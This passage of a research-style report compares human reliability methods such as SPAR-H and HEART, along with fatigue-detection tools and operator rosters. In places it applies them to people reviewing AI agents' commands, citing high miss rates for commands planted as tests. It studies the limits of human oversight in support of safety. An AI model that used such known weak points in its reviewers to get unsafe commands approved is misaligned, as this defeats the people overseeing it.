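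The second step is to rate eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. A factor gets an adverse rating only if it clearly affects performance in the case being assessed. Fitness for duty covers fatigue, illness, distraction, boredom, cold medicine that causes drowsiness, working in the early hours, and long periods of monitoring. Heat and noise count as stress.

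Each rating has a multiplier. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list these values for diagnosis, among others:

| Factor | Level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for duty | Degraded (for example, by a fever or long duty hours) | 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit (for example, after a stroke) | Failure certain |
| Stress | High (for example, from loud, continuous noise) | 2 |
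| Stress | Extreme (for example, from a threat to life) | 5 |
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 |
| Complexity | High | 5 |
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading | 50 |

In the third step, the analyst multiplies the base probability by all the multipliers. If the task includes both diagnosis and action, the analyst does this for each part and combines the results:

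*total = diagnosis + action − (diagnosis × action)*

With several adverse factors, the product for either part can exceed one, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

*HEP = base × M ÷ [base × (M − 1) + 1]*

where HEP is the human error probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers. This amounts to multiplying the *odds* of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) instead of the probability. Odds can rise without limit while the probability stays below one.

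The 2005 manual applies the correction whenever three or more factors are adverse. Whaley and colleagues apply it only when ordinary multiplication gives a result above one, so the calculated error probability can fall as conditions worsen. For a diagnosis with a combined multiplier of 100, ordinary multiplication gives a probability of exactly 1. If the multiplier rises to 200, the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.67. Using the correction in both cases gives 0.50 and 0.67, so the worse conditions at least get the higher probability.

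The fourth step adjusts for *dependence*, where one failure makes another more likely. The last step sets a minimum error probability of 0.00001. Whaley and colleagues point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours, so it makes little sense to claim that an operator has a one-in-a-million chance of error.

### HEART

HEART has nine generic types of task, which differ far more in their base probabilities than the two in SPAR-H. Five of them are:

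| Generic task | Base probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex, requiring a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or given scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid | 0.02 |
| Responding to a system command with help from an automated supervisory system that interprets the situation accurately | 0.00002 |

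The last of these assumes that the automation is correct, so it does not fit an operator whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. A programmer who approves an agent's commands with a quick glance is closer to the third, where the base error probability is 4,500 times higher.

The method also lists 38 *error-producing conditions*. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of the full effect is present:

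*HEP = base × [1 + A₁ × (M₁ − 1)] × [1 + A₂ × (M₂ − 1)] × …*

where *M* is the maximum multiplier and *A* is a share from 0 to 1. If a condition with a maximum of 3 is half present, the error probability doubles.

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reviewed three decades of research and proposed changing six multipliers and adding two. The table compares the values for operator conditions with those in SPAR-H.

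| Condition | SPAR-H | Original HEART | Revised HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill health | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 5 | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of sleep lost |
| Time of day | 5 | None | 2.4 |
| Boredom | 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Distraction or interruption | 5 | None | 4 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 2 to 5 | 1.15 | 2 |

SPAR-H applies the multiplier of 5 only once, even when several of the first five conditions are present. An operator who is ill, sleepy and distracted therefore gets the same multiplier as one who is only ill. A HEART analyst would instead multiply the separate values for each condition together.

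### An unwell operator at 03:00

Suppose an operator with a fever is working alone in a plant control room at 03:00 after sleeping badly. Two sensors disagree, and the automation is relying on the faulty one. The operator has about half an hour to work out what is wrong and switch to manual control. The displays, training and procedures are ordinary, and the room is quiet and cool.

If an operator's fitness for duty is degraded and every other factor is nominal, SPAR-H multiplies the base error probabilities by 5. The probability of a failed diagnosis rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the probability of a failed action rises from 0.001 to 0.005. For a task that requires both, the total probability of error is about 0.055.

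For HEART, the analyst might choose the complex task, which has a base error probability of 0.16. Illness applies in full, giving a factor of 1.2. If half of the sleep disruption applies, its factor is 1.05 with the original multiplier or 1.10 with the revised one. The revised version also applies the full factor of 2.4 for time of day.

| | SPAR-H | Original HEART | Revised HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
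| Base probability | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Effect of the operator's condition | × 5 | × 1.26 | × 3.17 |
| Probability of failure | 0.055 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The estimates range from about 1 failure in 18 to 1 in 2, mostly because the methods start from different base probabilities. HEART's base already includes the difficulty of a complex task, whereas SPAR-H treats difficulty as a separate factor. If the analyst rated the diagnosis as highly complex, the SPAR-H failure probability would rise to 0.25, close to the original HEART result.

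The methods also give different estimates of how much the operator's condition matters. Replacing the operator with someone healthy and alert would prevent 80% of failures according to SPAR-H, 68% according to the revised HEART and 21% according to the original HEART. A manager deciding whether to call in a replacement needs this percentage more than the total.

The revised HEART result is probably too high, because the multiplier of 2.4 compares the worst time of day, around 03:00, with the best, around 16:00. If the base of 0.16 describes an average hour, the multiplier for 03:00 should be less than 2.4.

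### Where the multipliers come from

Many of the SPAR-H values come from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. The base error probability for diagnosis, for example, is THERP's estimate for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. THERP had no suitable value for fitness for duty. According to Boring and Blackman, SPAR-H's developers found "little empirical evidence" for distinguishing levels of fitness, so the 1995 version used a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25.

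The 1999 revision replaced this with the current values, a multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness and certain failure for an unfit operator. Boring and Blackman describe the 5 as slightly more conservative than HEART's value, but HEART's multipliers for ill health and disrupted sleep were 1.2 and 1.1. The multiplier SPAR-H uses for a sick or sleepy operator is therefore mostly expert judgement.

HEART has a broader research base. Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers and kept 180 that reported errors, had at least ten participants per condition and used people representative of workers. They looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case for each condition. The evidence was still thin in places. They describe only one study in support of the higher environmental multiplier, which compared people's performance at 25°C and 10°C over ten days and found error ratios of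 1.9 and 1.4. Williams created HEART and his company helped pay for the review, so the review's favourable assessment of the method is not independent.

The low multiplier for sleep loss deserves particular caution. Bell and Williams report that human reliability falls by about 20% for every 24 hours of sleep deprivation. If this means 20% more errors, it gives their multiplier of 1.2, and an error probability of 0.05 becomes 0.06. But if it means the success rate falls by 20%, from 0.95 to 0.76, the error probability rises to 0.24, nearly five times the original. They also excluded studies that measured reaction time, which would rule out much of the research on lapses after sleep loss.

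Griffith (2013), in *Inclusion of Fatigue Effects in Human Reliability Analysis*, notes that most methods rely on expert opinion for these values and proposes using experimental data instead. Griffith and Mahadevan (2015), in *Human reliability under sleep deprivation*, apply the idea to SPAR-H. They collected experiments on how sleep deprivation affects reaction time, accuracy and lapses, and compared the error probabilities of sleep-deprived and rested people. The sleep-deprived probability divided by the rested one can serve as a multiplier. For example, if rested people failed 2% of the time and sleep-deprived people 6%, the multiplier would be 3.

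This replaces a guess with a measurement, but it is a measurement of the laboratory task. A lapse in a reaction-time test may not matter at all to someone with half an hour to diagnose a fault. The ratio also depends on how often people fail to begin with. Some of the monitoring results described earlier illustrate the problem:

| Task | Misses early | Misses late | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
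|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishler and Chen's simulated drive | 1.3% | 6.2% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Early laboratory vigilance tasks | 30% | 49% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's planted commands | 83% | 95% | 1.1 | 3.9 |

A multiplier taken from the simulated drive can't be applied to the planted commands, because 4.8 times 83% is about 400%. The odds ratios are closer together than the probability ratios, which is a reason to prefer SPAR-H's corrected formula when the base probability is high. With that formula, the multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness turns 1.3% into 6.2% and 83% into 96%, both very near the measured values. But it also turns 30% into 68%, which is far too high. The tasks differ in many ways, so the two good matches may be luck.

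SPAR-H's base error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis comes from nuclear control rooms, but testers reviewing an AI agent's commands missed 83% of the planted ones even early in the session. A multiplier for tiredness can't correct a base probability that may be wrong by a factor of 80. A company that relies on people to supervise AI agents would do better to measure its own base rate by planting harmless test cases in ordinary work.

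### Overlapping factors and disagreement between analysts

Analysts who agree on the facts of a case can still rate it very differently. For the unwell operator, one might rate only fitness as degraded and estimate a 0.05 chance of a failed diagnosis. Another might decide that the illness also makes the situation highly stressful and the fault moderately complex. Each of those ratings doubles the probability, which brings it to 0.2. A third might think the operator is coping, leave every factor at nominal, and get 0.01. The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest.

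To avoid this kind of double counting, Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to give two factors adverse ratings only if each affects performance in its own right, rather than as a side effect of the other. The advice is sensible but hard to apply to illness, which can cause stress and make a familiar task feel complicated.

Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, argue that SPAR-H's definitions encourage disagreement. For example, one SPAR-H guidance document places time pressure under available time, while another places it under stress. They think this overlap helps explain the correlation Boring found between ratings of time and stress. In the US HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC published in 2016, teams using the same method sometimes reached substantially different estimates for the same simulated emergencies.

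One proposal would replace the fitness-for-duty factor with a narrower one for fatigue. It would multiply the error probability by 1.3 for a task on a night shift and by 5 for a very long task that is demanding or monotonous. The 1.3 reflects Folkard's finding of roughly 30% more accidents on night shifts, and it may understate the effect on a task that depends on alertness.

Laumann and Rasmussen's narrower factor would leave out illness, drugs and distraction, which they consider too unlikely to matter in safety-critical organisations, although the European pilot survey suggests otherwise. They also suggest that noise and temperature may have too little effect to include, at least in the petroleum control rooms they studied. They present these proposals as work in progress.

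Bell and Williams defend the use of rough numbers. They argue that researchers broadly agree on which conditions matter and how they rank, and disagree mainly about how large their effects are. HEART, for instance, has a multiplier of 11 for a shortage of time but only 1.4 for boredom. Even if both numbers are wrong by half, a manager with a limited budget should deal with the time shortage first.

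This defence works well for large differences but less well for ranking the operator's conditions against each other. Both methods imply that a severe shortage of time does more harm than illness or a poor night's sleep. But the original HEART ranks ill health (1.2) above a poor environment (1.15), while the revision puts the environment well ahead at 2. SPAR-H cannot separate illness from sleepiness because both fall under the same multiplier. An employer choosing between better sick pay and shorter night shifts would need other evidence.

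### Sleep loss, noise and heat together

Multiplying the effects of several conditions assumes that each one raises the error probability by the same factor whether or not the others are present. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the real effects may not multiply and that the conditions may not be independent. Experiments that combine conditions suggest that these concerns are justified.

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Wilkinson tested people on a continuous reaction task after normal sleep and after a night without sleep, in quiet and in loud noise. Both sleep loss and noise could impair performance, but noise reduced the harm done by sleep loss. D. W. J. Corcoran had reported a similar effect a year earlier. The arousal account explains this, because noise raises alertness in people who have too little of it. If noise only used up mental resources, it should have made sleep-deprived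 people perform worse.

Heat and sleep loss can impair people in different ways. In a 1959 experiment by R. D. Pepler, warmth made people less accurate, whereas lack of sleep made them less active. An operator who is both hot and sleepy might therefore respond less often and make more mistakes when responding. A single error probability combines missed responses and wrong ones, although their consequences may be very different.

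W. F. Grether and colleagues tested heat, noise and vibration together for the US Air Force in 1971. The combined impairment was less than the sum of the separate effects.

These experiments were small and used short laboratory tasks. Conditions can also worsen each other's effects. For example, sleep loss does more harm in the early hours of the morning than in the afternoon.

Suppose sleep loss alone doubles the errors on a task and noise alone raises them by half. Multiplying the two effects gives three times as many errors when both are present. The true figure could be less than double if noise partly offsets sleep loss, or more than triple if the two conditions reinforce each other.

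NRC staff have since developed a method that combines conditions differently. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) divides the operator's work into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and coordinating with other teams. The analyst estimates the chance of failure for each relevant part and separately calculates the chance of running out of time. Mental fatigue, noise, and heat or cold are distinct factors, so the analyst does not have to classify them under "fitness" and "stress".

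A few factors, such as how familiar the situation is, set the base probability in IDHEAS-ECA. The others have weights, whose effects the analyst adds:

*HEP = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]*

With weights of 5 and 2, the additive rule raises the error probability by a factor of 6, instead of 10 under multiplication. Adding is less likely to exaggerate the risk when many conditions are mildly adverse. But it cannot represent one adverse condition offsetting another, as in Wilkinson's results, because every adverse weight increases the total. Directly testing the combinations that an operator often faces, such as night work in a hot cab, would be more reliable than either rule.

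### Two operators with a common cause

Operators who work together share conditions and influence each other, so a second operator is more likely to miss a fault when the first has missed it. If each has a 0.05 chance of missing a fault and their failures were independent, both would miss it with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 faults. Because their failures are linked, the actual probability is higher.

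THERP has five levels of dependence, with a formula for each. If *p* is the second operator's ordinary error probability, the chance that they fail after the first has failed is

*moderate dependence: (1 + 6p) ÷ 7*

*high dependence: (1 + p) ÷ 2*

Multiplying this chance by the first operator's 0.05 gives the probability that both fail.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first | Chance that both fail | Frequency |
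|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 in 400 |
| Low | 0.098 | 0.0049 | 1 in 205 |
| Moderate | 0.19 | 0.0093 | 1 in 108 |
| High | 0.53 | 0.026 | 1 in 38 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |

The second operator catches 95% of the first one's misses if their errors are independent, but slightly fewer than half under high dependence. The dependence levels are rules of thumb, and the choice between them again depends on the analyst.

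Whaley and colleagues look for dependence mainly in a shared mistaken idea of what is happening. Misleading instruments can give both operators the same mistaken idea, and a lack of feedback can leave it uncorrected. A checker who stands beside a trusted colleague without filling in a form is likely to repeat the colleague's mistake. A programmer who reviews an AI agent's command after seeing a colleague's approval is in much the same position. New information, a different location or the passage of time can help the second person think afresh.

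A shared condition such as a night shift can make two operators fail together even if they never speak. In SPAR-H, the analyst represents this condition by applying the same multiplier to each operator's error probability, so the joint probability is multiplied by it twice. If degraded fitness raises each operator's probability of a failed diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.05, the probability that both fail rises 25-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0025.

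Averaging over day and night hides this effect. Suppose two operators always share a shift, and a third of their shifts are at night. Each misses 2% of faults by day and 11% at night, which averages 5%. Treating their failures as independent with the average figure gives 0.0025. The correct calculation handles day and night separately:

*⅔ × 0.02² + ⅓ × 0.11² = 0.0043*

The true risk of joint failure is 70% higher than the risk calculated from the average, and 94% of the joint failures happen at night. This risk is still less than half of THERP's figure for moderate dependence. In this example, the shift pattern alone would not justify assuming moderate dependence, but one tired operator trusting the other's judgement might justify it.

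A cooling failure in a control room affects everyone in it at once. If it puts two operators under high stress, SPAR-H doubles each one's error probability, which quadruples the chance that both fail. If the computers overheat too, an analyst who uses the automation's normal error rate will underestimate the danger, even after adjusting both operators' error probabilities.

Infections are less synchronised, because one person usually catches the illness from the other a few days later. Suppose each operator works 5% of their shifts while impaired by an infection. If the illnesses were unrelated, both would be impaired on 0.25% of shifts. If the operators infect each other and half of their impaired shifts coincide, both are impaired on 2.5% of shifts, ten times as many.

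Adding more reviewers does not solve the problem. Four independent operators, each with an error probability of 0.05, would all miss a fault about 6 times in a million. NRC guidance on good practice recommends a floor of 10 in a million for the joint probability of several human failures, mainly so that analysts consider dependence before claiming a lower figure. Whaley and colleagues accept a lower figure if the analyst can justify treating the failures as nearly independent, which would be hard to do for four people on the same night shift.

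## Detecting an operator who is no longer fit

Human reliability analysis can estimate how often tired or sick operators fail, but it cannot identify which operators are tired or sick on a given shift. Employers and carmakers have six main methods for identifying them. All six infer the operator's condition from something easier to observe, such as eyelid position or steering.

| Method | What it measures | State inferred | What it misses |
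|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The operator's own rating | Sleepiness or illness | Impairment that the operator does not notice or prefers to hide |
| Reaction-time test before duty | Slow and premature responses | Low alertness | Impairment that develops later in the shift |
| Camera | Eyelid closure and gaze direction | Drowsiness or distraction | A wandering mind behind open eyes |
| Body sensors | Heartbeat, breathing, sweat or brain waves | Low arousal or mental fatigue | Distraction, and fatigue that produces different bodily signs |
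| Control inputs | Steering and lane position | Drowsiness | Any impairment while the automation steers |
| Acknowledgement button | Whether the operator presses it in time | Being awake and present | Inattention in someone who presses it out of habit |

Self-report is the cheapest method, and it can reveal problems that no sensor is designed to detect, such as a migraine. But people who sleep too little for weeks hardly notice their decline, and pilots who fear losing their licences hide illnesses. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025), an analysis of existing datasets, found objective ratings more sensitive to drowsiness than people's ratings of themselves.

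### The psychomotor vigilance test

In the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a person watches a box on a screen and responds as fast as possible whenever a running millisecond counter appears. The standard version lasts 10 minutes, with random gaps of 2 to 10 seconds between signals. Its best-known score is the number of lapses, or responses slower than 500 milliseconds. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* also counts responses slower than three seconds as "behavioral microsleeps", because people's eyes are closed during about 95% of them. Responses made before the counter appears count as false starts, so guessing does not improve the score.

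A three-minute version is more practical before a shift, though slightly less sensitive. Its gaps last one to four seconds, and a lapse is any response slower than 355 milliseconds, so a 400-millisecond response counts as a lapse on the short test but not on the long one. *Differential effects of caffeine, acute aerobic exercise, and placebo on mental fatigue* reports that earlier research supported this stricter limit for the short test.

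Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, analysed 95,493 short tests taken by staff of a US air ambulance company. Staff failed if they had 12 or more lapses and false starts, and they failed 2.1% of tests overall. At the start of a shift, they failed 4.5% of tests after less than four hours' sleep and 1.5% after seven to nine hours. The test therefore responds to sleep loss outside the laboratory, but people who had slept less than four hours still passed more than 95% of their tests.

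The pass mark may be too lenient. Scores of 8 to 11 errors still pass, although Mollicone and colleagues associate them with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04%, or with a fifth day of only four hours in bed. They also excluded tests with an average response slower than one second as poor data, which could have removed results from some of the sleepiest people. They did not compare scores with accidents. All nine researchers worked for the test's vendor or the air ambulance company.

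Staff in the company's control centre, whose work most resembles remote supervision, failed 4.2% of tests, compared with 0.8% for pilots. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to schedules, but they had no data on age. People also failed more often during a shift (3.7%) than at the start (2.0%), so a test before duty is not enough. But an operator cannot take a three-minute test while watching a live system. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes the same problem for air traffic controllers.

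### PERCLOS and eye cameras

A camera can monitor operators without interrupting them. The most established measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyes are at least 80% closed:

*PERCLOS = frames with eyes at least 80% closed ÷ all frames × 100%*

A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 1,800 a minute. If the operator's eyes are at least 80% closed in 270 of them, PERCLOS is 15% for that minute.

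*PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reviews the evidence on PERCLOS, a measure of how much of the time a person's eyes are mostly closed. In a 1998 experiment, ten people stayed awake for 42 hours, and PERCLOS tracked their lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), which measures reaction time, better than brain waves or blinks did. PERCLOS also detects poor vigilance when people are listening for sounds, so drooping eyelids accompany a general loss of responsiveness and don't only block the view.

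Studies differ in how they define PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are closed. Some count an eye as closed when it is less than 30% open instead of 20%, and some exclude ordinary blinks. Someone who blinks 15 times a minute, for 0.2 seconds each time, has a PERCLOS of 5% if blinks count and zero if they don't. *Fusion of Multiscale Features Via Centralized Sparse-attention Network for EEG Decoding* (2025) uses a driving dataset that includes blinks and sets the limit for fatigue at 35%. That limit would not suit a device that excludes blinks.

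Results outside driving simulators are mixed. Among 89 people in automated cars on a motorway, PERCLOS was higher at night than by day. On a closed track, 29 hours without sleep raised it in drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in those aged 50 to 65. It also did not change in ten people who operated a simulated drone during 28 hours awake. This result is worrying for remote supervision, but the device may have been at fault, because it also recorded no change during a PVT. In another experiment, two devices tested on 22 people gave conflicting results on whether a night without sleep had any effect.

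Software that recognises closed eyes can also fail on new people or cameras. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) tested six models using a score that weights open and closed eyes equally, where 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.96 to 0.98 on five people from the same dataset who were left out of training. On a second dataset, recorded in more natural conditions, they scored 0.21 to 0.78. The second dataset labelled blinks rather than closed eyes, which may explain part of the drop.

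Florez-Zela then trained the models on the second dataset and added noise, blur and changes in brightness to the test images. Each model missed more than half of the open eyes or more than half of the blinks under at least one condition. Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, report that their own model was 99.1% accurate at recognising the state of an eye, not at recognising a tired driver. Adjusting simpler eyelid and mouth thresholds to each driver improved accuracy by 2 to 3%. Training data can also be misleading, because some drowsiness datasets show people pretending to be sleepy (*Blinking Beyond EAR*, 2025).

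### Body sensors on trains and in automated cars

Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested several sensors on professional train drivers, 14 in a simulator and six others on a real track in Saxony. Each drove for 15 minutes, did a demanding memory task for an hour, then drove for another 15. Average sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale rose from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the track.

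In both places, drivers breathed more slowly on the second drive, and the time between their heartbeats varied more. Both changes are signs of lower arousal. Blink duration, sweating and brain waves showed no clear pattern of fatigue. Bosch and colleagues recommend heartbeat and breathing sensors as the most promising, but none of their paired statistical tests was significant. The study also had no comparison group that rested for the hour, so the changes might mean that drivers had relaxed after an unfamiliar start. On the real train, vibration and overloaded wireless connections caused sensors to fail, and only three of the six drivers had usable blink data.

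The memory task also causes active fatigue rather than the passive fatigue of monitoring. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) came closer to the supervisory job in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, where participants had a 50-minute simulated drive at level 3 automation and no other task. Signs of sleepiness appeared in 80% of participants, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their hearts beat more slowly and less regularly, and they blinked more often.

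The two studies agree about heartbeats but not about brain waves. Bosch and colleagues expected beta waves to become stronger with fatigue, whereas Coyne and colleagues found that they became weaker relative to other waves. Neither study tested a detector on new people, and a change in a group's average does not show that a sensor can identify a tired individual. Heartbeat variability also increased with noise in an experiment described earlier, so a loud room could cause a monitor to report fatigue falsely. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* found that bodily signs differ with the cause of drowsiness, so a model trained on one kind of drowsiness may miss another.

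### Steering and acknowledgement buttons

Production cars have long used driving behaviour to detect signs of drowsiness. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, Volvo's first system used a camera to track lane position, and many later systems analyse steering, often together with journey time and time of day. A sleepy driver tends to make fewer small corrections and more large, sudden ones. This method works only while a person is driving, because smooth steering by the automation doesn't indicate whether the person supervising it is alert.

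Different measures can also give conflicting results. In *Effects of Prolonged Monotonous Driving on Lane Change Performance, Visual Attention* (Sahar, Dirix and colleagues, 2026), 16 people drove about 107 kilometres of dull simulated motorway. Their lane-keeping got worse, but they looked at lane-change signs sooner after the drive than before it. A steering monitor might have rated them as impaired and a gaze monitor as more attentive. Practice may explain the faster glances, because the drivers had already done the same sign task before the drive.

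Railways have traditionally used acknowledgement devices, such as a pedal or handle that the driver must operate at intervals. If the driver collapses, the device detects the missed response within one interval. But drivers learn to respond automatically while paying little attention to the track. In the simulator study by Bosch and colleagues, drivers missed the prompts about as often on the second drive as on the first, although they felt much sleepier on the second. These devices therefore detect sudden incapacitation far better than fatigue.

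### False alerts and the threshold

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alerts when impairment is rare. Suppose operators are impaired during 2% of their working hours. A monitor raises an alert in 80% of impaired hours and stays silent in 95% of fit ones. Engineers call these percentages its *sensitivity* and *specificity*, so "sensitivity" here means the hit rate rather than *d′*. In 1,000 operator-hours, 20 are impaired and 980 are not:

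*correct alerts = 0.80 × 20 = 16*

*false alerts = 0.05 × 980 = 49*

*share of alerts that are correct = 16 ÷ (16 + 49) = 25%*

A fit operator who works 40 hours a week gets about two false alerts a week. A higher alert threshold would reduce false alerts but increase misses, as the table shows for three thresholds with the same *d′* of about 2.5.

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Impaired hours detected, out of 20 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
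|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56% | 99% | 11 | 10 | 53% |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Low | 95% | 80% | 19 | 196 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about eight false alerts for each extra impaired hour detected, and lowering it from middle to low adds 49. Whether the extra detections justify the false alerts depends on what happens after an alert. A chime that suggests a short break is a minor interruption, though too many could cause alarm fatigue. Replacing an operator is expensive, so it requires stronger evidence.

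One solution is to warn the operator privately at a low threshold and require a second check before replacing them. If the second check were as accurate as the monitor at the middle threshold and its errors were independent of the monitor's, 84% of confirmed alerts would be correct. But the two checks together would confirm only 13 of the 20 impaired hours. The errors may not be independent, because getting up to take a test could briefly rouse a drowsy operator.

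The threshold should also depend on the time of day. If operators are impaired 10% of the time around 04:00, 64% of the same monitor's alerts are correct. An employer can reasonably act on weaker signs at 04:00 than at 10:00.

### EU warning rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the rules for drowsiness warning systems in new cars, vans, buses and lorries that can exceed 70 km/h. The system must switch on automatically above that speed and analyse how the person is driving. It must warn drivers who reach level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (sleepy and making some effort to stay awake), and it may warn them at level 7. Drivers can silence the warnings but cannot turn off the system.

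The Commission called the technology relatively immature and set performance requirements it considered attainable. Manufacturers can validate a system with as few as ten participants, each of whom must become drowsy enough to need a warning at least once. If a system detected 8 of 10 such episodes, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The reference scale also relies only on participants' ratings of their own drowsiness. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that validating against it measures the wrong thing, although Optalert sells a competing measure.

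The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) sets separate rules for distraction warnings, which applied from 7 July 2024. That date was for new vehicle types, and the requirement extends to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026, according to *Monitoring eyes* (2023), a post on an investors' forum. Under the regulation's *Annexes* (European Commission, 2023), the car must warn drivers who look down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds.

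These limits would not necessarily have helped the BlueCruise driver in San Antonio, who looked at his screen for no more than 1.6 seconds at a time. Under the rules, a very brief glance away does not reset the count, but manufacturers set the threshold, which can be as low as 0.05 seconds. The distraction system may also switch off while a driver-assistance system with its own suitable monitoring is active, so protection during level 2 driving can depend on that other monitor. By default, the official spot checks use test drivers without glasses, hats, masks or beards, so passing them does not show that a system works for people who have any of these.

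Similar rules are spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026, the UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted a drowsiness-warning rule based on the EU's and a matching rule on distraction, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents falls outside the definition. A camera system that also labelled operators as angry or unhappy would probably fall within it. An employer that used AI to evaluate workers' performance from the same data could also be subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Data protection law applies in all these cases.

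### Privacy, discipline and adaptation

A camera aimed at someone's face all day records much more than eyelid movements, and a heartbeat sensor might reveal a medical condition. The vehicle rules reduce this intrusion by prohibiting systems from identifying the driver and limiting them to the data they need to function. An employer could apply the same limits in a control room by processing images on the device and keeping only the alerts. But if only the operator sees an alert, nobody else can step in when the operator ignores it.

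Workers may also fear that employers will use alerts to discipline them. In the example above, three-quarters of alerts were false, so punishing people for alerts would mostly punish fit operators. It would also give tired operators a reason to defeat the monitor. The air ambulance company let crew members withdraw from duty without penalty, which gave them less reason to hide fatigue. A policy can treat deliberate misconduct separately from fatigue. Uber, for example, had good grounds to dismiss operators who used their phones while supervising a test car.

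People may also learn to satisfy a monitor without paying attention, as drivers can by glancing up just before a gaze alert. Prompts are harder to answer out of habit if they come at unpredictable times or require operators to understand the current situation. However, questions about the road did not improve hazard detection in Mishler and Chen's experiment. Combining several measures makes a monitor harder to cheat but requires collecting more personal data. Operators may also be more willing to risk working while tired if they expect the monitor to wake them.

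### Measuring the surroundings instead of the person

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a way to estimate an operator's workload without cameras or body sensors. In their example, a submarine sailor reviews cybersecurity alerts while also helping to operate the combat systems, and software would estimate the sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high load, and sailing deep would normally count as low load.

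When the sailor is under high load, the software would handle more of the minor alerts itself and show only the most serious. It would separately estimate the risk of a cyberattack, which rises when outside communications are open, and show more alerts when that risk is high. It would keep a record of every alert it handled and regularly send some to a person for review.

Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis rather than a result. Workload is also only part of fitness. The software would give the same estimate for a sailor who had slept eight hours and one who had slept three. It would also rate a sailor on a quiet watch in deep water as having plenty of capacity, because it doesn't account for passive fatigue. A company that supervises robotaxis could test the idea by checking whether the number of requests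 in an agent's queue predicts the agent's accuracy on planted test cases, and whether adding hours awake improves the prediction.

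## Work schedules, staffing and the control room

An employer that takes a tired or sick operator off duty needs a replacement, so fitness checks work only if the schedule includes spare staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving cars or trucks how they manage their remote staff. Several replies are unusually detailed, but they are the companies' own descriptions, written to a critic. Waymo mentions an outside audit of its training and daily operations but reports no findings on fatigue.

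### The companies' rosters

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks day and night, has the longest shifts of the four companies that described theirs. Its remote specialists work 12 hours at a time, three or four days a week (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table compares the four companies. Zoox, Motional and Nuro did not say how long their shifts last.

| Company | Shifts | Breaks | Fitness checks | Phones and noise |
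|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks of unstated length, away from the workstation | Fatigue training, time off for fatigue, drug and alcohol tests on suspicion | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation |
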